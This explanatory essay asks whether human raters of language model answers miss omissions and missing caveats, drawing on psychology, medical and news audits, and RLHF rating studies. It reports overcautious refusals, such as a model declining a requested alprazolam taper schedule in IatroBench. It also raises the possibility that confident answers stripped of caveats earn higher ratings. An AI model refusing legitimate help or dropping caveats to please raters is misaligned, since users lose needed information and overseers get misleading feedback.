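# Do human raters of language model outputs miss omissions and missing caveats?

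## What is an omission, and why might a rater not see it?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely heavily on human ratings. Paid raters judge how good the models' answers are, and the developers train the models to produce more answers like the ones raters liked. This method depends on raters seeing what is wrong with an answer. A rater may overlook a missing sentence because, unlike a false one, it isn't on the page, or may notice the gap and think little of it.

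Suppose a man tells a language model that he takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what he can take for a sore back. The model replies that ibuprofen relieves muscle pain, that adults commonly take 200 to 400 milligrams at a time, and that taking it with food is easier on the stomach. Each of these claims is true, so a rater who checks them one by one will find nothing to correct. But the answer omits that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious internal bleeding.

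The absent warning is an omission, meaning information that an answer needed for its purpose but does not contain. It is also a missing caveat, which is the omission of a warning, exception, limit of scope or statement of uncertainty that the reader needed. Other omissions are of plain facts, as when the man also asks how long to wait before seeing a doctor and the answer doesn't tell him. An answer with one or more omissions is incomplete. A commission error is a false, invented or altered statement in the answer, such as a daily limit of 12,000 milligrams where the package leaflet has 1,200. The difference between an omission and a commission error is sometimes small. If the model had added that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the man would face the same bleeding, but the fault would be a commission error, and a rater could look up the claim.

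Every answer leaves out almost everything that is true, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if the answer needed it. The kind of information an answer needs depends on its purpose. The same sentences about ibuprofen would be a decent reply to a nursing student who wanted to know the usual dose. How much information it needs depends on the standard applied. A pharmacist might insist on stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy as well as warfarin, while a general reader would be content with the bleeding risk alone. Researchers who want to count omissions therefore set the standard before anyone judges the answer. They may write a checklist of what the answer should contain, or delete a fact from a complete text so that they know what is missing and where. If they leave the standard open, two careful raters can disagree about whether something is an omission.

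### From a rating to a trained model

Developers collect several kinds of ratings. An overall rating is one score or preference for a whole answer, based on whatever criteria the rater finds important. An aspect rating is a score for one named quality, such as completeness or factuality. In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some raters are crowdworkers, who are paid online and have no training in the subject of the answer. Others are experts, such as physicians for the question about ibuprofen. Unless the rating form includes an item for completeness, it may not prompt the rater to consider what is missing.

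Pairwise comparisons are the usual raw material for training. Developers use them to build a reward model, a model that learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. For any answer A it produces a number r(A). The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal reward, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developers then have the language model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting point. The whole procedure is called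 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model is trained on the raters' choices, not on whether the man with the sore back ended up in hospital. If raters are equally likely to choose an answer with the warfarin warning and an otherwise equal answer without it, the fitted difference in reward is about zero, and training does not push the language model towards including the warning. If both answers lack the warning, the comparison provides no information about it, however alert the rater was.

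### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that raters miss omissions runs together three claims, and a study can support one of them while leaving the others open.

Low detection is the claim that reviewers fail to report many of the omissions in the answers they review. To test it, a researcher removes material from complete answers and asks reviewers what is missing. The detection rate is the share of these omissions that reviewers report. The researcher must also include intact answers, because a reviewer who calls every answer incomplete would have a detection rate of 100 percent without distinguishing incomplete answers from intact ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact answers that reviewers wrongly flag as incomplete.

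Asymmetry is the claim that reviewers detect omissions less often than commission errors of similar importance. A low detection rate for omissions does not establish this, because people overlook many false statements too. A clean test would give some reviewers the ibuprofen answer with the warfarin warning deleted and others the same answer with the warning turned into a false assurance. Both groups would have the same instructions and the same amount of time. The instructions need careful wording, since reviewers asked to find errors may notice a gap and not think it counts as an error.

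Low weighting is the claim that raters who notice an omission take little off the overall rating for it. To test this, a researcher has to make sure that the rater knows about the omission, either by pointing it out or by asking for a list of flaws before the rating. The researcher then compares how much the overall rating drops with how much it drops for a false statement of similar importance that the rater also knows about.

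Overall ratings alone don't show whether raters missed an omission or noticed it and gave it little weight. The average drop in the rating is roughly the share of raters who notice the omission times the average number of points they take off for it. If deleting the warning lowers the mean rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, one rater in ten may have noticed and taken off two points, or all of them may have noticed and taken off 0.2. In the first case, raters need help finding omissions. In the second, they need different instructions about what matters, unless they are right that the omission was small.

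### The search argument

The main reason to expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than false statements is that they have to work out for themselves what might be missing. A reviewer can look for false statements by checking each sentence, but looking for omissions requires thinking of what a good answer would contain, checking the text for each item, and deciding when to stop thinking of more. A reviewer can therefore catch the missing warning only if they think of an interaction with warfarin. If three reviewers in ten think of it, at most 30 percent will notice that the warning is missing, however carefully they read.

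Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer of an answer key written by a language model can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but finding a missing entry amounts to doing the author's job again. Their AI reviewers caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *AbsenceBench* that language models located inserted lines more easily than removed ones.

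As an argument about people, this is plausible but flawed, because a reviewer can read a false sentence without realizing it is false. Anyone who doesn't know the right dose will miss a believable wrong one. Some omissions, on the other hand, are easy to notice because the reviewer already knows what to look for. Anyone who has read a few medical answers expects the advice to see a doctor. So omissions should be much harder to notice than false statements when the missing item is specific and unexpected, but only slightly harder, or even easier, when it is standard. Experiments are needed to measure the average difference.

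### Experiments on presence and absence

The psychology experiments below tested how people and animals respond when something is missing, but none measured ratings of language model answers. The subjects were pigeons, car mechanics and many students, who judged cards, diagrams and imaginary products. The results are a reason to test whether raters miss omissions, but they can't replace that test.

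In 1969 Jenkins and Sainsbury reported experiments in which pigeons learned when pecking a lighted key would bring food. Looney and Griffin (1978) describe the design in *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature*. For one group, a black dot on the key marked the trials with food, and for another group it marked the trials without food. The dot was equally informative for both groups, but the birds learned clearly better when its presence meant food. Animals and people learn more easily from the presence of a thing than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect.

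Newman, Wolff and Hearst demonstrated the feature-positive effect in people in 1980. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes their task. Participants looked at cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and were then told whether they were right. They needed 17.8 trials on average to discover the rule when the good cards were those with a certain symbol, such as a triangle, but 62.9 when the good cards were those without it. One explanation Rassin discusses, which resembles the search argument, is that people only have to recognise a symbol that is present, but have to recall an absent one from an unlimited number of things that might be missing. Rassin adds that nobody has properly tested this or the rival explanations.

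The effect is less dependable than those two averages suggest. Rassin gave 82 students ten similar puzzles, five where the solution was a present symbol and five where it was an absent one. On average, the students solved 2.93 of the presence puzzles and 2.52 of the absence puzzles. About 40 percent solved more presence puzzles, another 40 percent solved the same number of each, and 20 percent solved more absence puzzles. All the examples for a puzzle were on one page, so the students did not have to remember earlier cards, which may partly explain the small gap. In an earlier study, Rassin suppressed the effect by telling people that the solution was sometimes a missing symbol.

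Looney and Griffin reversed the effect in pigeons. They replaced the dot with a tone that sounded together with the light, and the birds did better when the tone meant no food, partly because the birds in the other group hardly pecked. When the tone came before the light, the usual effect returned. Each group had only five birds. Still, the leading account of the pigeon results at the time was that birds peck at whatever best predicts food, and that has no obvious counterpart in a person reading an answer.

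A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein is closer to the rater's situation, because participants had to judge whether a written list covered its subject. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which something can go wrong, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a category for all other problems. Some students saw a pruned tree with three of the branches removed. All the students estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each category. The instructions said that the named categories probably did not cover everything, and students could count any missing causes under "all other problems".

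If people accounted for the removed branches, the share under "other" on a pruned tree would rise by as much as those branches had received on the full tree. It rose by much less. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap |
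|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but in their figures the mechanics did somewhat better. On the same pruned tree, the students moved about 16 percent of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics about 41 percent. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, too few to give either reading much support. The worry for raters is that an answer listing three causes of a symptom may look as if it lists them all.

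People can also know that something is absent and give it too little weight. Bayes' rule gives no reason to discount a missing clue. Whether a clue is present or absent, that fact changes the odds between two hypotheses by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the letter B is on 90 of the 100 cards in one deck and on 50 of the 100 in another. A card with a B favours the first deck by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. A card without a B favours the second deck by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1, so the absence of a B is much the stronger clue here.

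Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 126 students problems of this type. The students saw tables of how common each letter was in each deck, learned which letters were on a drawn card and which were not, and then chose the deck the card more likely came from. The letters on the card always pointed to one deck and the absent letters to the other. The students relied too much on the letters that were present, and this explained most of their choices, right and wrong. It made little difference whether the tables showed how often each letter was present, how often it was absent, or both. Because the experimenters told the students which letters were absent, the result is evidence about how people weigh absences, and hardly any evidence about whether they notice them.

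Cherubini and colleagues also mention a contrary result from Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead (1981), who studied diagnosis in a real clinic and found no significant tendency among physicians to underrate the value of an absent symptom. They were cautious about this finding because some absent symptoms may have occurred with present ones that the physicians were really using.

### Omission neglect and what reduces it

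Consumer researchers have come closest to studying overall ratings of this kind, because they ask people to score a product from an incomplete description. They call the failure to notice or allow for missing information "omission neglect". *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) summarises a 1992 study in which people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera about as highly, and with as much confidence, from a few good features as from many. The article also reports three experiments on why this happens.

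In one of them, 171 students read comments on four features of a touring bicycle. The experimenters then took the description away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, the students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of four others that other students had read about. The description had supplied part of the standard by which they would judge the bicycle. If the same thing happens with language models, an answer that covers dose, food and pain relief may lead a rater to think that such an answer is about those three things. The students may just have been polite, assuming that people mention what is relevant. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt that it accounts for the whole effect, because the students who knew most about bicycles showed no significant difference. They named 2.22 of the features they had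 read about and 1.78 of the others, though there were only 18 of these students.

Seeing a fuller description alongside the incomplete one also helped. Another 83 students rated a car from its price and three good features, on a scale from −4 to +4. Those who saw the car alone gave it 1.29. Those who also read about a second car, with six good features that the first description lacked, gave it 0.66. Their confidence did not fall significantly. This suggests that pairwise comparison may help raters notice an omission, as long as the other answer contains the missing item. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the drop in the rating may have occurred because the second car sounded better.

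Their last experiment tested something close to a checklist. Before rating a car, 98 business students divided 100 percent of importance among its features. Half were given a list of the three features in the description, and the rest a list of nine features. Both lists also included "all other attributes". Students gave the three described features 80.8 percent of the importance with the short list and 34.7 percent with the long one. The car's mean rating was 1.65 with the short list and 0.31 with the long one. (The article prints these two means in the opposite order, but its text makes clear which is which.) Seeing a longer list of criteria in advance therefore made a large difference to the rating, larger than a fuller rival did in the previous experiment. However, none of the three experiments asked people to name what was missing, so the ratings could have moved because people noticed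 more gaps or because they cared more about gaps they had already noticed.

A rater's distance from the question may also matter. In the experiments in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people noticed omissions unprompted more often when they judged something near at hand, or thought about it concretely, than when it was distant or abstract. Raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so the man with the sore back may seem too distant for them to think of the bleeding.

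Even a rater who notices an omission may give it little weight. One reason is omission bias, which is a separate finding from omission neglect. Rassin describes it as a tendency to react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows from an action than when the same outcome follows from doing nothing. A rater might likewise penalize the model more for a false assurance about warfarin than for silence about it. Another reason is that people fill gaps by guessing. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, argue that consumers who detect missing information often infer what it would have been, and that the inference leaves them more confident. A rater who sees that the ibuprofen answer doesn't mention warfarin, although the man did, may conclude that there was nothing to warn him about.

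## How common are omissions when answers are checked against a list?

Ratings can't show how many omissions answers contain, because a rater who overlooks an omission leaves no record of it. Several research teams have therefore decided what a text should contain and then counted what was missing. Most of them worked on medical text, where they usually found more omissions than false statements. The number of omissions they found depended heavily on what they agreed to count.

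### Listing the options first

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models' medical advice on 100 cases adapted from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They asked eight language models for good and bad ways to manage each patient. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Each option is one concrete action, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic at a particular dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 on whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm.

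These ratings make omissions countable. A model makes an error of omission if it fails to recommend an option the experts rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one they rated 3 or lower. Options rated in between count as neither. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the urine test or the advice on when to come back would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission. The grader marks each item on the list as present or absent, which avoids the hard step in the search argument, thinking of the missing item while reading the answer.

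In the December 2025 version of the study, which covered 31 models, the worst model gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2 percent of cases. Omissions made up 76.6 percent of severe errors but 50.2 percent of all harmful errors. In a 2026 revision with newer models, the rate of potential severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of severe errors. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a policy of doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

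The share of errors that are omissions depends partly on the make-up of the list. If a list has many essential actions and few dangerous ones, even a model that picks options at random will make mostly errors of omission. The grading, done by a language model, was also strict, and an answer that implied an action without stating it was often scored as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor answering a colleague's question may not regard as part of the job. However, the list came from eight language models, so an action that none of them produced is probably not on it, and leaving that action out is not counted as an omission.

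### Notes checked against the conversation

Auditors of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations, can set the standard more simply, by comparing the note with what the doctor and patient said. The main experiment in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers, but the paper also cites three human audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of all errors.

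The audits used different methods. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes and flag errors in the resulting notes. Omissions were 83 percent of one product's 66 errors and 54 percent of the other's 61. Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated consultations to five products, graded the notes with a rubric for each case, and found that 76.3 percent of errors were omissions. Kernberg and colleagues, who reported the highest share, had two experts check notes written by ChatGPT-4 against a list of key elements drawn from the transcript and the script.

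Clinicians also omit facts from their notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes of mock consultations with the transcripts and found material discrepancies in all of them, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56 percent of discrepancies of all grades. Researchers often judge AI-written notes against notes like these, so an AI note that repeats the clinician's omission will look complete. But the standard seems demanding, since no note met it, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the conversation.

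In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination, a type of commission error, if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

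| | Sentences marked | Sentences checked | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 |

The omission and hallucination rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The omission rate was a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but an average note had 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. Among major errors, the ratio was 3.4 to one. Counting only serious errors therefore lowered omissions' share of errors from 90 to 77 percent in this study, whereas it raised their share in NOHARM.

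These findings do not show that reviewers are more likely to miss an omission than a hallucination. If a doctor signing these notes overlooked half of the omitted sentences and half of the hallucinated ones, nine out of ten overlooked errors would still be omissions, because omissions were more common to begin with.

### Missing context in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large audit of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had a different result. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to a common set of 30 questions in May and June 2025. One criterion was context, meaning whether the answer had enough information and relevant perspectives for a non-expert to understand the matter without being misled.

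The journalists found significant problems with context in 14 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy and 31 percent for sourcing. Copilot did worst on context, at 23 percent, while the other three were at around 10 percent. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out that a diver had died preparing for it almost a month earlier, causing a long delay.

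ChatGPT's answer to a question about climate change described it as having intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which sounds like a small minority. The answer omitted the source's caveat that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events in detail, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

The 14 percent figure is a looser measure of omissions than the medical figures. The journalists had no list of required facts for each question, so they had to decide what was missing. The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4 to 24 percent between broadcasters, perhaps partly because they applied the criterion differently. The 14 percent may also include answers with irrelevant information, which the companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) classes as a context problem.

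At least two things could explain why context problems were less common than accuracy problems. Some of the questions, such as who the Pope is, need little context. The journalists also worked without a list, so they may have missed omissions that a list would have revealed. Finding out which explanation is right would require writing a list for each question and checking the same answers again.

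### How the standard changes the count

The standard for counting an error can greatly change the total, even when the texts stay the same. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is a census of errors in 565 notes by three commercial scribes. One AI model proposed errors, and a panel of AI reviewers decided which of them to count. For a sample of 115 notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, the researchers had the same model review the same evidence under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible case against it. The lenient one was to accept it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

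The model accepted 9.3 percent of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79 percent under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one accepted error was 27.8 percent under the strict instruction and 96.5 percent under the lenient one. These figures include errors of every kind, not only omissions.

The share of errors that are omissions also depends on the reviewer. In the census as a whole, omissions were 23.1 percent of the accepted errors, compared with 54 to 86.3 percent in the human audits. The strict panel had accepted 24.6 percent of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1 percent of the proposed omissions. A reviewer can check whether a statement is fabricated by looking for it in the transcript, but must judge whether an absent fact belonged in the note, so an instruction to reject anything arguable will remove most proposed omissions. When Fox and colleagues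 compared two strict reviewers from different model families on the sample, omissions were 22.3 percent of the errors that one accepted and 33.9 percent of those that the other accepted.

The gap between the census and human reviewers nearly disappears when both count affected notes instead of individual errors. In the census, 15.4 percent of notes had at least one accepted omission. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18 percent. The methods differed so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

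Neither instruction gives the true rate. Two clinicians who did not know the panel's verdicts reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that the strict count is too low for clinical purposes. However, the same clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they reviewed, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown.

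*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the scoring rules. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios in which a model's caution was likely to conflict with what the user needed, and listed six to eight critical actions for each. Two AI models scored the answers. One followed a detailed protocol and found some harm from omission in 551 answers. The other used a different rubric and gave 477 of those (86.6 percent) a score of zero for such harm. Gringras attributes the gap to the second rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal if the answer directs the user to help they can use. Two physicians who applied that rubric to 100 answers agreed with the AI scorer at least about as well as they agreed with each other.

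In one scenario, a patient with ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no prescriber asks how to taper off it safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule, the one thing the patient asked for, but it warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. An auditor will see the missing schedule as a serious omission if they think the patient has already tried to get a prescription, but as caution that leaves little out if they think the patient still can.

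### Harmless brevity

Many of the missing facts in these audits were unimportant. Asgari and colleagues classed 83 percent of their omissions as minor. In the census, Fox and colleagues had an AI model review why the panel had rejected 40 proposed omissions. The model classified 17 as rejected because the fact was immaterial, 9 because that type of note did not require it, 10 because it appeared elsewhere in the note, and 1 because it had never been in the conversation. It classified the other 3 as omissions the panel should have accepted. A physician who checked 10 of the 40 abstained on 2 and agreed with the panel on the other 8, including those 3.

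If a study counts every absent fact as an omission, its detection rate for raters will be too low, because raters are right to ignore some of those facts. Counting only the omissions that experts unanimously call severe gives stronger grounds for saying that raters should have noticed them, but leaves far fewer cases to test.

Omissions can fall even when the model is still told to be brief. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts on the same 25 consultations, and both prompts told the model to be ultra-concise. The later prompt also had a new template and named things to include, such as drug allergies and important symptoms that the patient did not have. With the later prompt, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74.

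## What do overall ratings reward, and how much does completeness count?

Raters whose choices train a reward model usually don't have a list or transcript to check the text against, as reviewers did in most of the audits. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols for collecting preferences don't specify what makes an answer better, especially when the raters are experts, so the reward model has to learn this from the raters' choices. Researchers also have to infer it, which they can do by comparing overall ratings with flaws that other people have marked in the same answers, or by asking raters for their reasons.

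### Ten types of error and one score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall ratings of texts with the errors found in them. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error. A different group imagined they had sent the prompt themselves and scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

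The ten types were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping what a chatbot can do (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes a figure in the article), and self-contradiction.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Their regression has the form

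score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀),

where each e is 1 if the crowdworkers marked that type of error and 0 if they did not. A weight w is the number of points by which the expected score falls when that error is present and the other marks stay the same. They fitted the weights with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets those with little support to zero.

Six of the ten error types had a weight above zero, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights, so Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single score is likely to hide these failures.

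The people who gave the scores never reported which errors they had seen, so a weight combines how often they noticed an error with how much they minded it. A small weight for factual errors therefore doesn't show that raters think accuracy is unimportant. Factual errors are harder to notice than refusals, since finding one can mean looking something up. Even the crowdworkers who were marking errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

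The Lasso can also understate weights, particularly for rare errors. In its usual form, and if the error types are unrelated, it lowers each weight by about 0.01/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of texts with the error and 0.01 is the penalty Hosking and colleagues chose. For an error in 1 percent of texts, the reduction is about one point. This may be why the four error types with zero weight were also the rarest. But it can't explain why refusals weighed more than factual errors. The crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2 percent of texts and factual errors in about 6 percent, so the penalty would have lowered the weight by about 0.5 points for refusals and 0.2 for factual errors.

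None of the ten types covers omission. Hosking and colleagues based their list partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The list includes repetition, which gives too much information, but has no type for giving too little. Refusal comes closest, since it leaves out everything the user asked for, but it is hard to overlook. The ibuprofen answer without the warfarin warning would pass at least nine of the ten checks, and a crowdworker would mark it as harmful only if they already knew about the interaction. Some raters may well have lowered their scores because of omissions, but the regression had no variable for them, so the study cannot show how raters weigh them.

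Adding completeness to the form would help only if raters can judge it separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some outputs written for a different prompt. The raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then affects their individual marks. If so, a rater who likes an answer might also mark it as complete.

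Asking raters to mark errors may also change how they score overall quality. The crowdworkers who marked errors gave an overall score afterwards, and these scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that checking for an error made people take it into account. Part of the difference could also arise because the same people gave both the marks and the scores.

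### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. They also annotated 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the authors |
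|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap was widest for authoritative texts, where the authors found about eleven times as many. The authors knew what they were testing, so their annotations were not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed errors even though their instructions told them to look for factual errors and check claims on Wikipedia or Google. Any test of asymmetry has to allow for such misses.

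Missed errors also affect the weights in the first experiment, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the crowdworkers there missed factual errors at the same rate as in the top row, but marked no false ones. About 17 percent of the unmarked texts would then contain an error, and the estimated weight would be about a sixth too small. False marks would shrink it further.

Texts that people rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers seemed more assertive to raters. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated texts, but it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, and raters dislike refusals. If assertiveness does raise scores, deleting a caveat could improve an answer's rating. The experiment did not test this, because it changed the tone of whole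 answers instead of removing particular caveats.

### The reasons that raters give

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, did count completeness. They hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They made 260 judgements of 140 pairs, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. In 75 pairs, one answer came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the other from a person. People wrote both answers in the other 65.

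Xu and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. They noted which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

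The comparison is too weak to show that experts care twice as much about completeness as crowdworkers do. With 50 explanations in each group, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −3 to 27 percentage points. The two groups also judged different answers to different questions. The crowdworkers' comments were optional and averaged 46 words, while the experts' explanations were required and averaged 174, which gave the experts more room to mention completeness. The experts' form also reminded them of it by asking whether both answers considered every aspect of the question and, if not, which aspect was missing.

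A rater who doesn't mention an omission in a comment may still have noticed it. If both answers have the same gap, the rater has no reason to mention it when explaining the choice. A rater who has already rejected an answer for a factual error may not bother to add that it is incomplete.

Raters' stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to what their ratings reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants' reasons for preferring a response corresponded more closely to their impressions of it than to measurable features of the text. So a rater who praises an answer as complete may be reporting an impression, without having thought about what the answer should contain.

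The explanations do show that an omission can sometimes decide an expert's choice. Two economists disagreed about a pair of answers on what toll roads are for. One preferred the answer that covered more uses, because the other answer described only one and the question called for a broader reply. Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of experts valuing different qualities, which they think makes a single overall preference close to meaningless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a similar problem: when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge by whichever quality stands out. Raters who judge this way will often notice a clumsy sentence more readily than a missing fact.

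### An omission that both answers share

A pairwise preference doesn't record an omission that both answers share, even when the rater notices it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the question was why people go bald on top but keep the hair on the sides. GPT-3's answer gave two reasons: follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone called DHT, and hair on the sides gets less sun. The human answer gave one theory, that growth of the skull and muscles at puberty stretches the tissue over the scalp. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, but added that baldness is due to genes and that 95 percent of cases are hereditary, which neither answer mentioned.

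The expert's preference label records only that GPT-3's answer won. To see what a reward model can learn from that, split the reward of an answer x into two parts, r(x) = s(x) + c·g(x). Here g(x) is 1 if the answer mentions genetics and 0 if it doesn't, c is the value of mentioning it, and s(x) covers everything else. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference in reward matters:

r(A) − r(B) = s(A) − s(B) + c·(g(A) − g(B)).

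Neither answer mentions genetics, so g(A) − g(B) is zero and c has no effect on which answer raters choose. They are just as likely to choose A if they give genetics no weight as if they give it more weight than the rest of the answer. Adding more raters for the same pair, even experts, would not help estimate c.

This problem is worst for the most common omissions. Suppose a model leaves out a certain fact in a share q of its answers, independently each time. Then a share 2q(1 − q) of answer pairs will differ on that fact, and only those pairs can provide information about it. That is half the pairs if the model omits the fact half the time, but only 18 percent if it omits it 90 percent of the time, and about 2 percent if it omits it 99 percent of the time. In practice, even fewer pairs may differ, because a prompt that leads a model to omit something once is likely to do so again.

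*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any property of an answer. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which concern properties that differ within its pairs, from the preferences raters express. Which properties differ depends heavily on how the developers produced the answers. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 models, pairs often differed in whether the model engaged with the question at all. In the Community Alignment dataset, one model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each prompt, so the pairs more often differed in content, such as whether an answer mentioned sustainability. To learn how much raters value a warning, developers could pair answers that contain it with answers that don't.

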